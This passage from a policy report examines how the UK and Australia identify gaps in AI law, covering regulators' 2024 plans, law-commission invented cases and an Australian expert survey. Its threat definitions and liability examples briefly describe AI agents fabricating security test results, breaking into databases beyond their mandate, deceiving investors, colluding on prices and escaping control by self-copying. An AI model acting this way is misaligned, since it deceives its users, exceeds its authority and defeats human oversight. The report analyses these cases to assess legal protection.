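
In February 2024 ministers wrote to 13 regulators and asked them to publish their approach to AI by 30 April. They asked the Office for Product Safety and Standards, part of the business department, to do the same. All 13 regulators replied, and the UK government's *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024) lists their plans. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, noted that the product safety office had not yet published its plan.

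The letters suggested four topics: the steps each regulator was taking to follow the white paper, the AI risks in the sectors it regulated, its skills compared with what it needed, and its plans for the next 12 months. They did not suggest that a regulator say whether its legal powers were adequate. The government had kept that question for its own review, although some regulators had already told ministers in 2023 that they lacked a statutory basis for applying the principles. (The white paper does not name them.)

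The plans are therefore more useful for learning about regulators' staff and funding than about the law. techUK thought that the four digital regulators had written the most comprehensive plans and had the resources to carry them out: the communications regulator Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). It thought that the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) desperately needed resources, and it called the energy regulator's plan "light".

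Regulators have since said more, including in evidence to Parliament that appears in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). The law firm Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* reviews what each had done by early 2026. The table combines these later accounts with the 2024 plans.

| Regulator | Legal powers | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|
| ICO (data protection) | Says existing law deals suitably with AI, and that it has sufficient powers | Says it could do more with more, but works within its budget |
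| EHRC (equality and human rights) | Can enforce the Equality Act more strongly than the Human Rights Act | Budget of £17.1 million, frozen since 2012 |
| MHRA (medicines and devices) | Device rules under review, with no binding changes for AI by early 2026 | About three full-time staff on AI devices in 2024, with 7.5 planned a year later |
| Ofcom (communications) | Some chatbots and image generators do not fall squarely within its online safety remit | Around 100 technology experts and 60 AI specialists |
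| FCA (finance) | Plans no rules specific to AI | Well resourced, in techUK's view |
| CMA (competition and consumers) | Found that it lacked jurisdiction in four of five inquiries into AI partnerships | Data and technology unit of 80 people |

Most of the complaints are about capacity. In 2023 the EHRC told ministers that it could not expand its work on AI without government funding, according to Computer Weekly. In its 2024 plan, it cited the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software called Horizon led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of people who ran local branches. It warned that the systems now in use were "many times more powerful and complex" and that it lacked the resources to regulate them as it wished, Local Government Lawyer reported in *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond to risks*. The commission's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson,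 told Parliament that the frozen budget amounted to a 35 per cent cut over ten years, during which the commission had also taken on new duties such as gender pay gap reporting.

The government's £10 million was small compared with such needs. Split equally, it would have given each of the 14 bodies about £700,000, whereas ministers had given £100 million to the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. techUK thought the money would help with discrete projects but would not raise the regulators' overall funding.

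The MHRA had about three people available to apply the British rules on medical devices, and only asking regulators produces this sort of evidence. By reading their own law on medical devices, Australian officials could establish which software it covers, but not how many people were available to apply it.

### Places with no regulator to ask

The Ada Lovelace Institute had identified a deeper problem in July 2023. It welcomed the idea of common principles but asked who would apply them in parts of the economy that no single regulator oversees. It gave four examples:

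- recruitment and employment, which nobody monitors comprehensively, even inside regulated industries;
- public services such as policing and education, where the network of regulators is uneven;
- the work of central government departments, such as paying benefits and detecting tax fraud;
- unregulated private businesses, such as shops.

Its explanation was that Britain built strong regulators for activities that seemed dangerous at the time, such as banking and medicines, and those activities overlap only partly with the ones in which AI now carries significant risks. Elsewhere, people must rely mainly on data protection and equality law. AWO's analysis for the institute found this protection weak for both benefit claimants and workers.

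The list of bodies that received the minister's letter supports the institute's point. It includes two education regulators, but no police inspectorate and no body that oversees the tax authority or the benefits system. For recruitment, the government had to rely on the ICO and the EHRC, whose remits cover the whole economy. Any survey of regulators has this limit, because an area without a regulator has nobody to respond.

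Ministers responded with separate measures, including the risk register to identify risks that fell between remits, a promised review of the remits themselves, and new guidance to help employers use AI in hiring. Central departments would also have to publish records of the algorithmic tools they used. These measures were reasonable, but none put a regulator in charge of the areas on the institute's list. The institute had asked the government to say how the principles would apply there, and had also suggested an AI ombudsman to take people's complaints.

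The ICO's later work on recruitment supports parts of the institute's case and complicates others. The ICO ran voluntary audits of companies that sell AI hiring tools. According to Bird & Bird, the ICO found tools that let employers filter candidates by protected characteristics, tools that inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity, and companies that had scraped millions of profiles from job sites and social media. It made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them. So an area without its own regulator can still receive some oversight. But the ICO could act because the tools processed personal data, and it has no general power to judge whether an employer's hiring methods are sound.

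The institute's worry looks justified for central government. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the tax authority had used AI to find parents who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country, and that in 63 per cent of cases the parents had not permanently left. Some, for example, had come home across the Irish land border and so did not appear in the data. She compared such areas unfavourably with health care, where her commission can work through a strong sector regulator. She also said that police forces first used live facial recognition in 2016 and that the government was only now looking into regulating it.

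In October 2025 the institute's Michael Birtwistle told the same committee that Britain regulated AI "only incidentally and not well" and still had big gaps in coverage, Computer Weekly reported.

### After 2024

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the sector-by-sector approach but changed its emphasis. According to Bird & Bird, the Conservative white paper had envisaged regulators enforcing the law against harmful AI, whereas Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 encouraged them to promote innovation. The head of the FCA told firms that it would not "come after you every time something goes wrong". By early 2026 neither the FCA nor the energy regulator Ofgem had taken enforcement action over AI, and Ofgem still considered its existing framework appropriate.

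Other regulators have used their powers. In November 2025 Ofcom fined the operator of an AI "nudification" site, which makes fake nude images, for failing to check its users' ages. It also opened an investigation into the Grok chatbot on the social network X. The CMA examined five partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. It lacked jurisdiction over four of them, usually because the larger company had not gained enough control. Amazon's investment in Anthropic instead fell outside the tests for turnover and market share. Bird & Bird thinks that a newer test, which Parliament passed in 2024, might have caught it. Regulators can thus discover the limits of their powers more reliably by trying to use them than by describing them in a plan.

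Labour had also promised a law on the most powerful models. In October 2025 a witness told Parliament's human rights committee that consultation on it had reportedly slipped into the new year. The witness also said that the government described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and expected it to do little about systems such as ChatGPT. No government AI bill had appeared by February 2026. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a backbench peer, has proposed his own bill, which would create an AI Authority whose duties would include checking regulators' responsibilities for gaps. Parallel Parliament, a site that tracks parliamentary business, still listed his bill for the 2024–26 session in April 2026, but such bills seldom become law without government support.

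The central team is difficult to trace after 2024. In February 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the government's approach to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. He pointed to the AI Security Institute, a Regulatory Innovation Office and the AI Growth Lab, a scheme for supervised trials, but did not mention the risk register. In the same session, recorded in the committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), the MP Chi Onwurah reminded him that a Commons committee had asked for a regulatory gap analysis in 2023. Officials may well continue some of the work under other names, but Onwurah would have had little reason to raise the request again if the government had published a full analysis.

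Narayan did name one gap, in the Online Safety Act. The Act covers search services, pornography sites and services where users encounter each other's content. A chatbot that provides none of these falls outside it, even if it discusses suicide with a teenager. Narayan called the gap a theoretical possibility, since the Act already covered most of the risk, and said the government had sought powers in the Crime and Policing Bill to close it. He credited the discovery of the gap largely to conversations across Parliament. Smakman argued that "wellbeing" products, which overlap with these chatbots, probably escape medical device law as well.

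### How far regulators' answers can be trusted

Three weeks before Narayan gave evidence, the committee's chair had asked Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC whether any harms from AI fell through the gaps between them. Ofcom's Andrew Breeze replied that "nothing immediately springs to mind", partly because the other two regulators covered the whole economy. He then mentioned chatbots and image generators as activities at or beyond the edge of Ofcom's remit. The ICO does have authority over a chatbot company's use of personal data, so the company is regulated to that extent. But data protection law was not written to stop a machine from encouraging self-harm, and a list of the companies each regulator covers would not reveal that gap.

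The ICO's William Malcolm was confident that his office had enough powers. A member then asked him about companies that train models on personal data from the internet. Malcolm replied that data protection law had stood the test of time. But he conceded that people have a right to have their data deleted and that a trained model cannot delete it, so regulators must decide whether filters and blocks are an acceptable substitute. He also said there were undoubtedly new tensions for the government to look at. The ICO's reach over foreign companies is unsettled too. The regulator won an appeal in October 2025 against the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which then got permission to take the case to the Court of Appeal.

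Regulators also have interests that can shape their answers without any dishonesty. A regulator that admits its powers are weak may encourage companies to test them, and may strengthen the case for a new AI regulator that would take over part of its field. A regulator that wants a larger budget has reason to emphasise what it cannot afford. The British regulators expressed confidence in the law and complained about money, which fits these interests, but the same answers would also fit if the law were adequate and the money were short. Stephenson's budget is on the public record, but a claim to have enough legal power is harder to check until somebody challenges it in court.

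Some gaps will not appear in any regulator's answer. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI with medicines, which need approval before they can be sold in Britain, and asked the three regulators whether any of them could refuse approval to a new AI product. Malcolm said that companies must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of data, but that it had no veto. Stephenson's commission has no such power either. Narayan later confirmed that most British regulation assesses AI after release, apart from conditions on automated decisions and the AI Security Institute's work with developers. Whether Britain should require approval is a political choice. The 2024 letters could not have raised it, because they covered only the sectors and activities that Parliament had already given each regulator.

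## Testing invented cases: law commissions and commissioned lawyers

A lawyer, unlike a regulator, can start from an injured person. The lawyer writes down a concrete set of facts, such as who bought the system, what it did and who was hurt, and then asks what a client would want to know: who is liable, what the client would have to prove, which regulator could investigate, what the client would recover, and whether they could afford to bring a claim. Eventually the lawyer can only guess at an answer. They record that point as a possible gap, change one of the facts and go through the questions again.

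Testing the law against invented cases, as law students do in exams, suits AI because the facts need not have happened yet. Australia's Treasury rejected several changes to consumer law because it lacked evidence that the present law was failing. An invented case cannot supply that evidence, but it can show, before anyone brings a claim, which step would fail. The results depend heavily on which cases the lawyers think of.

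### AWO's three cases, and four more

AWO's 2023 study had a third invented case besides the shift-allocation system and the bank's mortgage software, which analyses applicants' biometric data (measurements of the body, such as the face or voice). In it, the Department for Work and Pensions uses a chatbot that runs on a general-purpose model to advise people on benefits. The Ada Lovelace Institute published the ratings for all three cases on AWO's five questions.

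| Case | Legal requirements in advance | Regulator likely to prevent the harm | Finding and proving the harm | Right to redress | Using the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | Limited | Unlikely | Low to medium | Medium | Impractical |
| Mortgage | Medium | Medium | Poor | Good | Practical |
| Benefits chatbot | Low | Very unlikely | Poor | Medium | Practical |

Each person faces a different obstacle. The worker has some chance of finding out what happened, partly because employment law entitles her to a statement of her pay. But a tribunal can help her only if she has the right employment status or can show discrimination, and neither route covers working conditions that have become worse. The mortgage applicant has the best remedy of the three, a free ombudsman, but she would struggle to discover that she needs it, because she cannot see how the software scored her and may think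 the bank turned her down for ordinary reasons.

The benefits claimant can appeal against a decision and take a complaint as far as the Parliamentary Ombudsman. The department's compensation scheme may not cover losses resulting from the bad advice, such as the cost of a loan she took out in the meantime. Only the ICO could stop the chatbot beforehand, and it would be unlikely to, because it takes a light-touch approach to public bodies, as AWO noted. AWO thought it unrealistic to expect the ICO and the EHRC to protect people reliably from AI harms, because they lacked the powers, resources and information and had not always used the powers they had.

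AWO also tested its cases, which involved nearly ordinary technology, against hypothetical law. It made the unusual assumption that the government's white paper would take effect and Parliament would pass a pending data protection bill unchanged. The bill lapsed at the 2024 election, although the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on automated decisions in a similar way.

The ratings are one firm's judgement, and the institute that commissioned them wanted stronger regulation. A harm occurs in every case because the institute put one there, so the cases cannot show how often such harms occur. They are better for finding a weak step that nobody had looked for. Tennison describes AWO doing this again for the group Connected by Data. The lawyers chose situations, such as a police force relying on historical crime data, in which the people affected are not the people whose data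 the system uses. Most data protection rights belong to the person whose data it is, so a reviewer who always imagined that person as the victim would miss the difficulty.

In December 2025 the institute and AWO published four further cases, all about assistants that hold fluent conversations and adopt human roles. A "wellbeing" assistant misses signs that its user's mental health is worsening. Another assistant manages a person's purchases and investments badly, and a third gives a legal aid client wrong advice about housing or benefits. The fourth is a companion whose user gradually adopts more intolerant political views. The lawyers found "no meaningful protection" in any of the four cases, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025).

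Smakman, who worked on the study, gives reasons that apply well beyond these four people. Courts have not settled what a careful developer must do to stop an assistant inventing legal information, so a claimant cannot easily show that the developer fell short. The user's trust may also count against her, even though these products encourage it, because the law can expect people to limit their losses when they can.

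The political companion is a doubtful example of a legal gap. No law stops a friend or a newspaper from making an adult more intolerant, and many people would object if one did. Smakman replies that the companion's influence comes through a commercial relationship, in private, personalised conversation, and at scale. That is a fair argument for a new policy, but a lawyer cannot find a gap in existing law until somebody decides that the law ought to prevent this kind of influence.

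### Taking "driver" apart

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, independent bodies that recommend changes to the law, had much more time than AWO. In 2018, when no car on British roads was legally self-driving, the British government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles asked them to review the law on self-driving vehicles. They published three consultation papers between November 2018 and December 2020, received 404 written responses and held more than 350 meetings, according to IAAF's *Law Commission publishes report on autonomous vehicles* (2022).

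British road law put almost every duty on the driver, including obeying speed limits and red lights, driving carefully, insuring the car, checking its load and making sure that children wear seat belts. When a car drives itself, no single party can perform all of these duties. Suppose a self-driving car runs a red light while the person in the driving seat reads a book. A court could stretch "driver" to mean the reader, but it would then convict her for failing to watch the road when the point of the feature was that she need not watch it. The court could instead stretch the word to mean the manufacturer, but a manufacturer has no driving licence to lose and is not there to fasten a child's seat belt.

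So the two commissions divided the driver's legal responsibilities. They concluded that the driver could no longer be "the principal focus of accountability", as quoted in Autocar's *Law commissions outline legal proposals for self-driving cars*. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". McCormick (2022) explains in *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report* that this person is immune from offences arising from how the car drives, such as speeding and dangerous driving, but keeps other duties, such as those on insurance and loads. The company that put the vehicle forward for approval becomes the "authorised self-driving entity" and is responsible for how it drives.

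If the car does something that would be a crime for a human driver, a regulator works with that company to stop it happening again and can impose sanctions. SCL's *Law Commissions publish results of automated vehicles project* adds that some vehicles would have nobody in the driving seat. Their occupants would be passengers, and a licensed operator would oversee the journey.

All of this depends on when a car counts as driving itself. The commissions wanted a clear line between features that assist a driver, such as adaptive cruise control, and features that replace one (Scottish Law Commission, 2022). Their test was whether the vehicle would be safe even if nobody was monitoring it or the road. Mondaq's *Adapting road safety to autonomous vehicles* explains that a car can ask its user to take over and still pass, provided it does so clearly and in good time, but fails if it relies on its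 user to notice other events on the road. The user of a car that fails remains a driver, with all a driver's liabilities.

The first consultation paper also included some odd questions that only an invented case would raise, such as whether a self-driving car may mount the pavement to let an ambulance through, edge forward through a crowd of pedestrians, or briefly break the speed limit to avoid a collision. Human drivers decide these things on the spot, and the police mostly use common sense afterwards, but a manufacturer has to decide in advance for every car it sells.

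The commissions recommended offences for companies that mislead the regulator about safety or withhold information from it. People make those decisions, so a prosecutor can prove them in the normal way without looking for a guilty mind in the software. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 had already partly settled compensation, because it makes the insurer pay the victim first and then lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault.

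Parliament enacted most of the scheme in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, including the user-in-charge and the authorised company. The Act required approved vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is probably the best result any gap analysis in this field has had, since the law was passed before the product was lawfully on sale. But the courts have not yet tested the scheme, and it has been slow. In 2025 ministers expected to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027, nine years after the review began. The invented cases also omitted remote driving, for example from an office, and the Law Commission had to advise the government on that separately in 2023.

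### Singapore: sorting cases by human control

Singapore was already testing self-driving vehicles on public roads when the Law Reform Committee of the Singapore Academy of Law, a professional body for lawyers, took up the subject. In its *Report on the Attribution of Civil Liability for Accidents Involving Autonomous Cars* (2020), the committee considered how a person injured in a collision would get compensation if there was no human driver to blame. It compared negligence, product liability and no-fault compensation, and found drawbacks in all of them.

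In a negligence claim, the victim must show that somebody was careless. If a self-driving car hit her, she has to find the carelessness in the design or maintenance of the software, and an expert who can do that may charge more than an ordinary injury claim is worth. A claim against the manufacturer for a defective product is also difficult, because Singapore has no equivalent of the European rules that make producers liable without fault, and a pedestrian has no contract with the carmaker. No-fault compensation removes the need to prove carelessness, but somebody must pay for it, and it is hard to justify giving more to a person hit by a self-driving car than to a person hit by a careless human driver. The committee did not choose between these approaches.

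The committee went beyond cars in its *Report on Criminal Liability, Robotics and AI Systems* (2021). It found deliberate harm fairly easy to deal with, since a person who uses a robot to injure somebody is as guilty as one who uses a hammer. Unintended harm was harder. The committee sorted these cases by how much control a human kept: the human might make each decision with the system's help, supervise the system and be able to step in, or have no part once it was running. Criminal negligence fits the supervisor less well than the decision-maker, and in the third case it may not fit anybody.

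The committee considered three responses. A legislature could treat the AI system as a legal person and prosecute it, though it is hard to see what punishing a machine would achieve. It could create offences for people who rashly or negligently make or use a harmful program. Or it could copy workplace safety law, under which a company commits an offence if it fails to take reasonably practicable precautions, whatever its managers knew or intended. Prosecutors would then not need to link the accident to one person's state of mind. Categories based on human control may also last better than categories based on product, because they apply equally to a car, a trading program or an AI agent. The 2026 breach of Australia's Medicare portal raised the question of criminal intent in a real incident.

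### Causation and intent when software acts

The English Law Commission returned to the subject in *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper that covers AI in general and makes no proposals for reform. The commissioners argued that legal problems arise mainly because AI systems are autonomous, meaning they pursue objectives with little human direction, and adaptive, meaning their outputs change as they learn. An AI system has no legal personality, the status that allows human beings and companies to sue and be sued, so somebody else must answer for what it does. The commissioners called it a "liability gap" if nobody does.

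Their main example is a household robot. A company tests it thoroughly, follows every standard and trains it to avoid people. In one home, it injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can say why. It may have mistaken the child for rubbish, or calculated that the house would stay cleaner if the child stopped making a mess.

A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant's breach of duty caused the harm and that harm of that kind was reasonably foreseeable. The company would argue that nobody could have foreseen this harm after so many safe tests. The commissioners thought this argument weaker than it looks, because the law does not require anyone to foresee the exact mechanism, and even a very small risk can be foreseeable. It is plainly foreseeable that a robot moving around the same rooms as an infant might somehow hurt the child. The difficulty is breach, because if the company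 took every reasonable precaution, it was not careless and the family's claim fails. Working through the facts helps to locate the gap, which is at breach rather than at foreseeability, where most people would look first.

The commissioners did not say that the law should fill this gap. People already suffer harm for which nobody is liable, and in their view the question is whether such a result is unsatisfactory given the purposes of liability.

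Whether a victim must prove fault can depend on whether the AI is part of a physical product. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is a group of lawyers and academics led by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges. In a legal statement of July 2026, it concluded that the Act usually applies only where AI is part of a physical product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The robot qualifies, so the infant's family may not need to prove negligence. If the same model had run on a phone and told the parents to do something dangerous, the family would probably have to prove negligence. The Law Commission is now reviewing product liability, including how it applies to software.

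The commissioners' criminal example is a company that lets an AI system write to its investors without human checks. The system learns that false statements sell more of the company's investment products, and begins to make them. Making a false statement to induce an investment is an offence only if done knowingly or recklessly. The company did not know, since nobody read the messages. To be reckless, it must have been aware of the risk and taken it unreasonably. A company's state of mind generally has to come from some person within it, and here nobody had the required state of mind. If the prosecution cannot prove knowledge or recklessness, nobody is guilty, even though investors lost money because of the false statements.

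This gives companies a perverse incentive not to read their systems' messages, because a company that reads them acquires the knowledge that would convict it. The gap in the law may be narrower than the example suggests, though. Elsewhere, the commissioners call it well known that AI systems invent things, and say that lawyers must therefore check every case an AI system cites. A prosecutor could make the same argument against the company's directors. The directors would reply that they knew about mistakes but had no reason to expect a system that had learned to deceive, though that reply gets weaker with each published example of such behaviour.

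The tort of deceit poses a similar obstacle in civil law. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that a chatbot's false statement amounts to deceit only if the developer or user intended the falsehood or was reckless about it, and meant somebody to believe it. A cheated investor can still sue for negligent misstatement, for instance where the company presented the chatbot as speaking for it, but the criminal offence has no negligent version.

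Long supply chains are a further problem. The commissioners describe a hospital diagnostic tool for which one firm collects the data, another adapts a general-purpose model, and a third writes the surrounding software. The healthcare provider that uses the tool can switch it off but had little say in its design, while the data firm may have shaped it a great deal but never meets a patient. Courts faced a similar problem in 1932, when they held the maker of a bottle of ginger beer responsible to the woman who found a snail in it, although she had bought nothing from the maker. Parliament took another 55 years to make producers liable without fault.

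### Two answers to the same question

The taskforce concluded that English law can generally deal with AI harms without a special liability regime. Seven months earlier, AWO and the Ada Lovelace Institute had found no meaningful protection. The taskforce's statement is not law, but judges may well follow it. The High Court adopted the taskforce's 2019 statement on cryptoassets within weeks.

The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the taskforce asked whether a court could decide such cases using existing principles, while AWO asked whether the person would end up protected. The taskforce accepted that an opaque system may leave a claimant unable to show what would have happened without the defendant's carelessness, but noted, as Treasury had in Australia, that this problem is not unique to AI. It also considered only private law and non-deliberate harms, not regulators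 or criminal courts. Where nobody is at fault and the 1987 Act does not apply, it said, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", meaning on the victim. AWO would count that as a poor result, whereas the taskforce was describing a choice English law made long before AI.

The taskforce expects contracts to allocate most of the risk between the companies in a supply chain. But in 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that market power could push the risk down to the small businesses and individuals at the end of the chain, and it suggested legislation to redistribute liability. According to CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026), the head of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, welcomed the taskforce's work but said it should be easier to prove what caused a harm and who should pay. Clearer doctrine will help more with establishing who should pay than with proving what caused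 the harm.

The Law Commission ended its paper with the option of granting AI systems some form of legal personality. It called this "perhaps radical" and doubted that current systems were advanced enough, but thought it worth discussing before more advanced ones arrive. Legal personality would let a victim sue the system when no human or company is liable. But a court could recover nothing from a system without assets or insurance, and a developer might set one up specifically to take the blame. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* notes that criminal law would also need some way of punishing the system. The taskforce firmly rejected any suggestion that AI systems can be liable under existing law.

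### Why driving was easier to imagine

The automated vehicle review covered a capability that nobody could yet lawfully sell in Britain, while the other exercises have come nowhere near a complete scheme for general-purpose AI. The vehicle review got further partly because engineers had already imagined much of what the lawyers needed to consider. Since 2014 the industry had used a published scale of driving automation, from no automation to a car that can drive anywhere, so the commissions could ask about a type of car that was still in development. They could also draw on real events abroad, such as when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, eight months before the first consultation paper.

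Driving is also a single task, with a written standard for doing it well. The list of a driver's duties is long but finite, so the commissions could go through it and ask who should now perform each one. The state already approved vehicles before sale and required insurance, so it had a natural point at which to make a company accept responsibility.

General-purpose AI offers none of these. AWO's seven cases cover seven uses, and nobody knows how many other uses would have revealed a different gap. The invented cases also tend to have AI replace a person in an existing job. The robot replaces a cleaner, the investor system a press officer, and the hospital tool a radiologist. Capabilities without a human predecessor are harder to think of. The Law Commission mentioned one, in which two competitors' AI agents fix prices with each other without either company knowing, but did not work through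 who would be liable.

The same uncertainty affects negligence law. The taskforce thought developers of general-purpose models less likely to be liable for uses that nobody could foresee, or that others had not tested properly. Lawyers cannot write an invented case about a use they cannot imagine, and a victim of that use will have trouble showing that the developer should have foreseen it. But according to Pinsent Masons's summary, the taskforce also said that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does. An AI agent built on a general-purpose model is both very general and very autonomous, and English courts have yet to decide which quality should count for more.

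## Surveying experts: the Australian AI Legislation Stress Test

Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that works on long-term risks to humanity, surveyed 64 AI experts about the harm they expected from five threats posed by general-purpose AI. It published the results on 19 August 2025 as the Australian AI Legislation Stress Test.

Australians for AI Safety, a campaign group that Good Ancestors helps to organise, presented the survey in a press release, *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), as the kind of gap analysis the Productivity Commission had called for earlier that month. The trade press adopted this description, for example in InnovationAus' *Gap analysis shows existing laws ‘inadequate’ for AI age*.

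### Five threats and three questions

The fullest set of figures is in Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission on Australia's cyber security strategy. The charity defined the threats as follows:

- **Unreliable agent actions.** An AI agent pursues the goal its user intended but does it badly. For example, it reports that it has tested a system's security when it has made up the results.
- **Unauthorised agent actions.** An agent competently does something its user did not intend or had no authority to order. Asked for market research, it breaks into a confidential database.
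- **Open-weight misuse.** A developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and other people remove its safety features.
- **Access to dangerous capabilities.** A model gives unskilled people expert help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.
- **Loss of control.** An AI system escapes human control, perhaps by copying itself or by improving itself in ways its developers cannot follow.

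For each threat, the experts rated the adequacy of current Australian government measures, then estimated how likely the threat was to cause "moderate" or greater harm in Australia within five years and how severe the harm could be if it happened. Australia has no national risk assessment of its own, so the survey used the British one's method, according to The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025).

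Moderate harm starts at about 9 deaths or A$20 million in economic cost, and significant harm starts at 41 deaths or A$200 million. Severe harm is 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2 billion to A$20 billion, and catastrophic harm is anything above that. In the table, "likely" means a chance of at least 55 per cent.

| Threat | Current measures inadequate | Moderate or greater harm likely within five years | Significant or greater harm if it happens | Catastrophic harm if it happens |
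|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 78% | 71% | 48% | Not given |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% | 9% |
| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 52% | 67% | 17% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% | 42% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% | 54% |

Few respondents thought current measures were adequate. On open-weight misuse, 8 per cent called them adequate and 5 per cent moderately adequate. On unauthorised agent actions, the figures were 11 and 9 per cent. The experts ranked access to dangerous capabilities as the top policy priority, although they thought harm from unreliable agents was much more likely.

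The published shares also show some disagreement that is not visible in the medians. The median rating for loss of control was "catastrophic". If everyone answered, about a quarter of the panel expected only limited or moderate harm from it, and only a fifth chose one of the two levels between moderate and catastrophic, so an average of the answers would describe a view that few respondents held.

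### What a five-year horizon adds

Treasury demanded evidence of harm that had already happened, whereas the survey covered the next five years. A respondent in August 2025 could consider an AI system that did not yet exist, as long as she expected it to be built and to cause harm in Australia by August 2030. The survey could therefore include loss of control, which a department waiting for complaints could not have reviewed because there would have been none.

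The drawback is that each answer combines several forecasts. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a dangerous capability arrives in time, an 80 per cent chance that people then use it widely, and a 25 per cent chance that the safeguards fail badly enough to cause moderate harm. His answer would be the product of the three, 10 per cent. Another respondent might give the same answer because she expects the safeguards to fail but doubts that the capability will arrive before 2035. Evidence of faster progress should raise her answer much more than his. The survey's figures do not distinguish the two, so they give a government little help in deciding what to watch for.

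Respondents also judged future harm against current measures. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether to start work now, because reform is slow. Britain's reform of the law on self-driving vehicles, for example, will have taken nearly twice as long as the survey's horizon. But a rating of "inadequate" may mean either that the law has a gap today or that it will have one by 2030 if nobody changes it.

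### Likelihood and severity

In The Strategist, the authors put the chance of harm from dangerous capabilities within five years at 40 to 50 per cent, and added that the harm would cause 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2 billion to A$20 billion in damage each year. Readers could easily misread these figures together as meaning that the experts saw almost even odds of hundreds of deaths.

The answers do not support that conclusion, because the likelihood question had a much lower threshold. A single serious intrusion into a large company's computers could cost A$20 million. An expert who thought such an intrusion quite likely, and an attack that killed hundreds possible but rare, could have given both answers. The 42 per cent who chose "catastrophic" for dangerous capabilities were rating how bad the harm could be, not whether they expected it.

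The period that the severity figures cover is also unclear. The press release and the article present them as annual, but the severity key in the submission gives no period. Whether the figures are annual or cover all five years could change the five-year total fivefold.

### What "inadequate" measured

In the Australian AI Legislation Stress Test, experts rated government "measures", a term that could include policing, guidance and spending as well as laws. The press release reported this as a finding that current *laws* were inadequate. An expert who approved of the law on hacking but thought the police had too few investigators would have answered "inadequate", and so would one who thought that no law applied. The survey therefore cannot separate enforcement gaps from coverage gaps, whereas AWO's five questions did.

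For open-weight misuse, 86 per cent of the experts answered "inadequate", but they may have had different problems in mind. Breaking into a company's computers with a modified model is still hacking, so they can hardly have meant that no rule covers it. Some may have meant that the police would rarely catch the hacker, and others that nothing stopped the developer from releasing the model. Others may have doubted that any Australian measure could do much about weights that a foreign company had published and could not recall. More investigators would help with the first problem and a licensing law with the second, but the third would remain under almost any Australian law.

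The submission also uses legal argument to identify specific gaps, and two of these are more useful to a legislator than the survey percentages. One was that no rule required developers to check a model for dangerous knowledge, or banned the release of a model that had it. The other arises when a user gives an agent a lawful task and the agent completes it by breaking into a computer. Cybercrime offences need both a guilty act and a guilty mind, but here the agent commits the act and the user never intended it. The Law Commission's example of the company with the dishonest investor messages raises much the same problem.

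Between 78 and 93 per cent of the experts rated government measures inadequate on each of the five items. A sixth item on AI in medical devices would have made these figures more informative. The report's lead author, Greg Sadler, said nobody disputed that the TGA was best placed to manage that area, and the authors wrote in The Strategist that existing regulators had most AI risks under control. If most of the panel had rated the TGA's measures adequate, that would have been good evidence that the experts were distinguishing between well-regulated and badly regulated areas. If 80 per cent had rated them inadequate, the other five figures would look more like general pessimism about government.

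### Who answered

Good Ancestors, the charity that ran the survey, had already called for an Australian AI Safety Institute and an Australian AI Act in its *Australian AI Policy White Paper*. In March 2025, it was coordinating an election campaign for both policies, as described in *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*. The report that followed in August concluded that an AI Act was the best way to make developers assess their models and install safeguards. The institute and the Act were also the first two recommendations in the charity's submission to the cyber security consultation.

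The experts' answers may still be right, but this raises the question of how the charity found them. In its submission it described their fields as AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law, and in the press release it described their employers as top universities, law firms and AI labs. It did not explain in either document how it recruited them, how many people declined, how many respondents knew Australian law, or whether they saw the relevant statutes before rating them. It quoted three contributors in the press release: the head of AI safety at Arcadia Impact, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alexander Saeri, an AI governance researcher at MIT FutureTech. They are plausible judges of what AI might do, but an engineer who has never read the Criminal Code has little basis for judging whether Australian law can deal with it.

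People who agree to answer questions about AI threats are also likely to be more worried than those who ignore the invitation. The finding that most experts thought Australia unprepared is fairly robust to this bias. The 86 per cent on open-weight misuse is about 55 people, who would still have been a narrow majority if the charity had found 40 more experts and all of them had called current measures adequate. The finding about catastrophe is not robust. The 42 per cent who chose "catastrophic" for dangerous capabilities are about 27 people, and adding 40 who disagreed would have cut their share to roughly a quarter.

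### Structured expert elicitation

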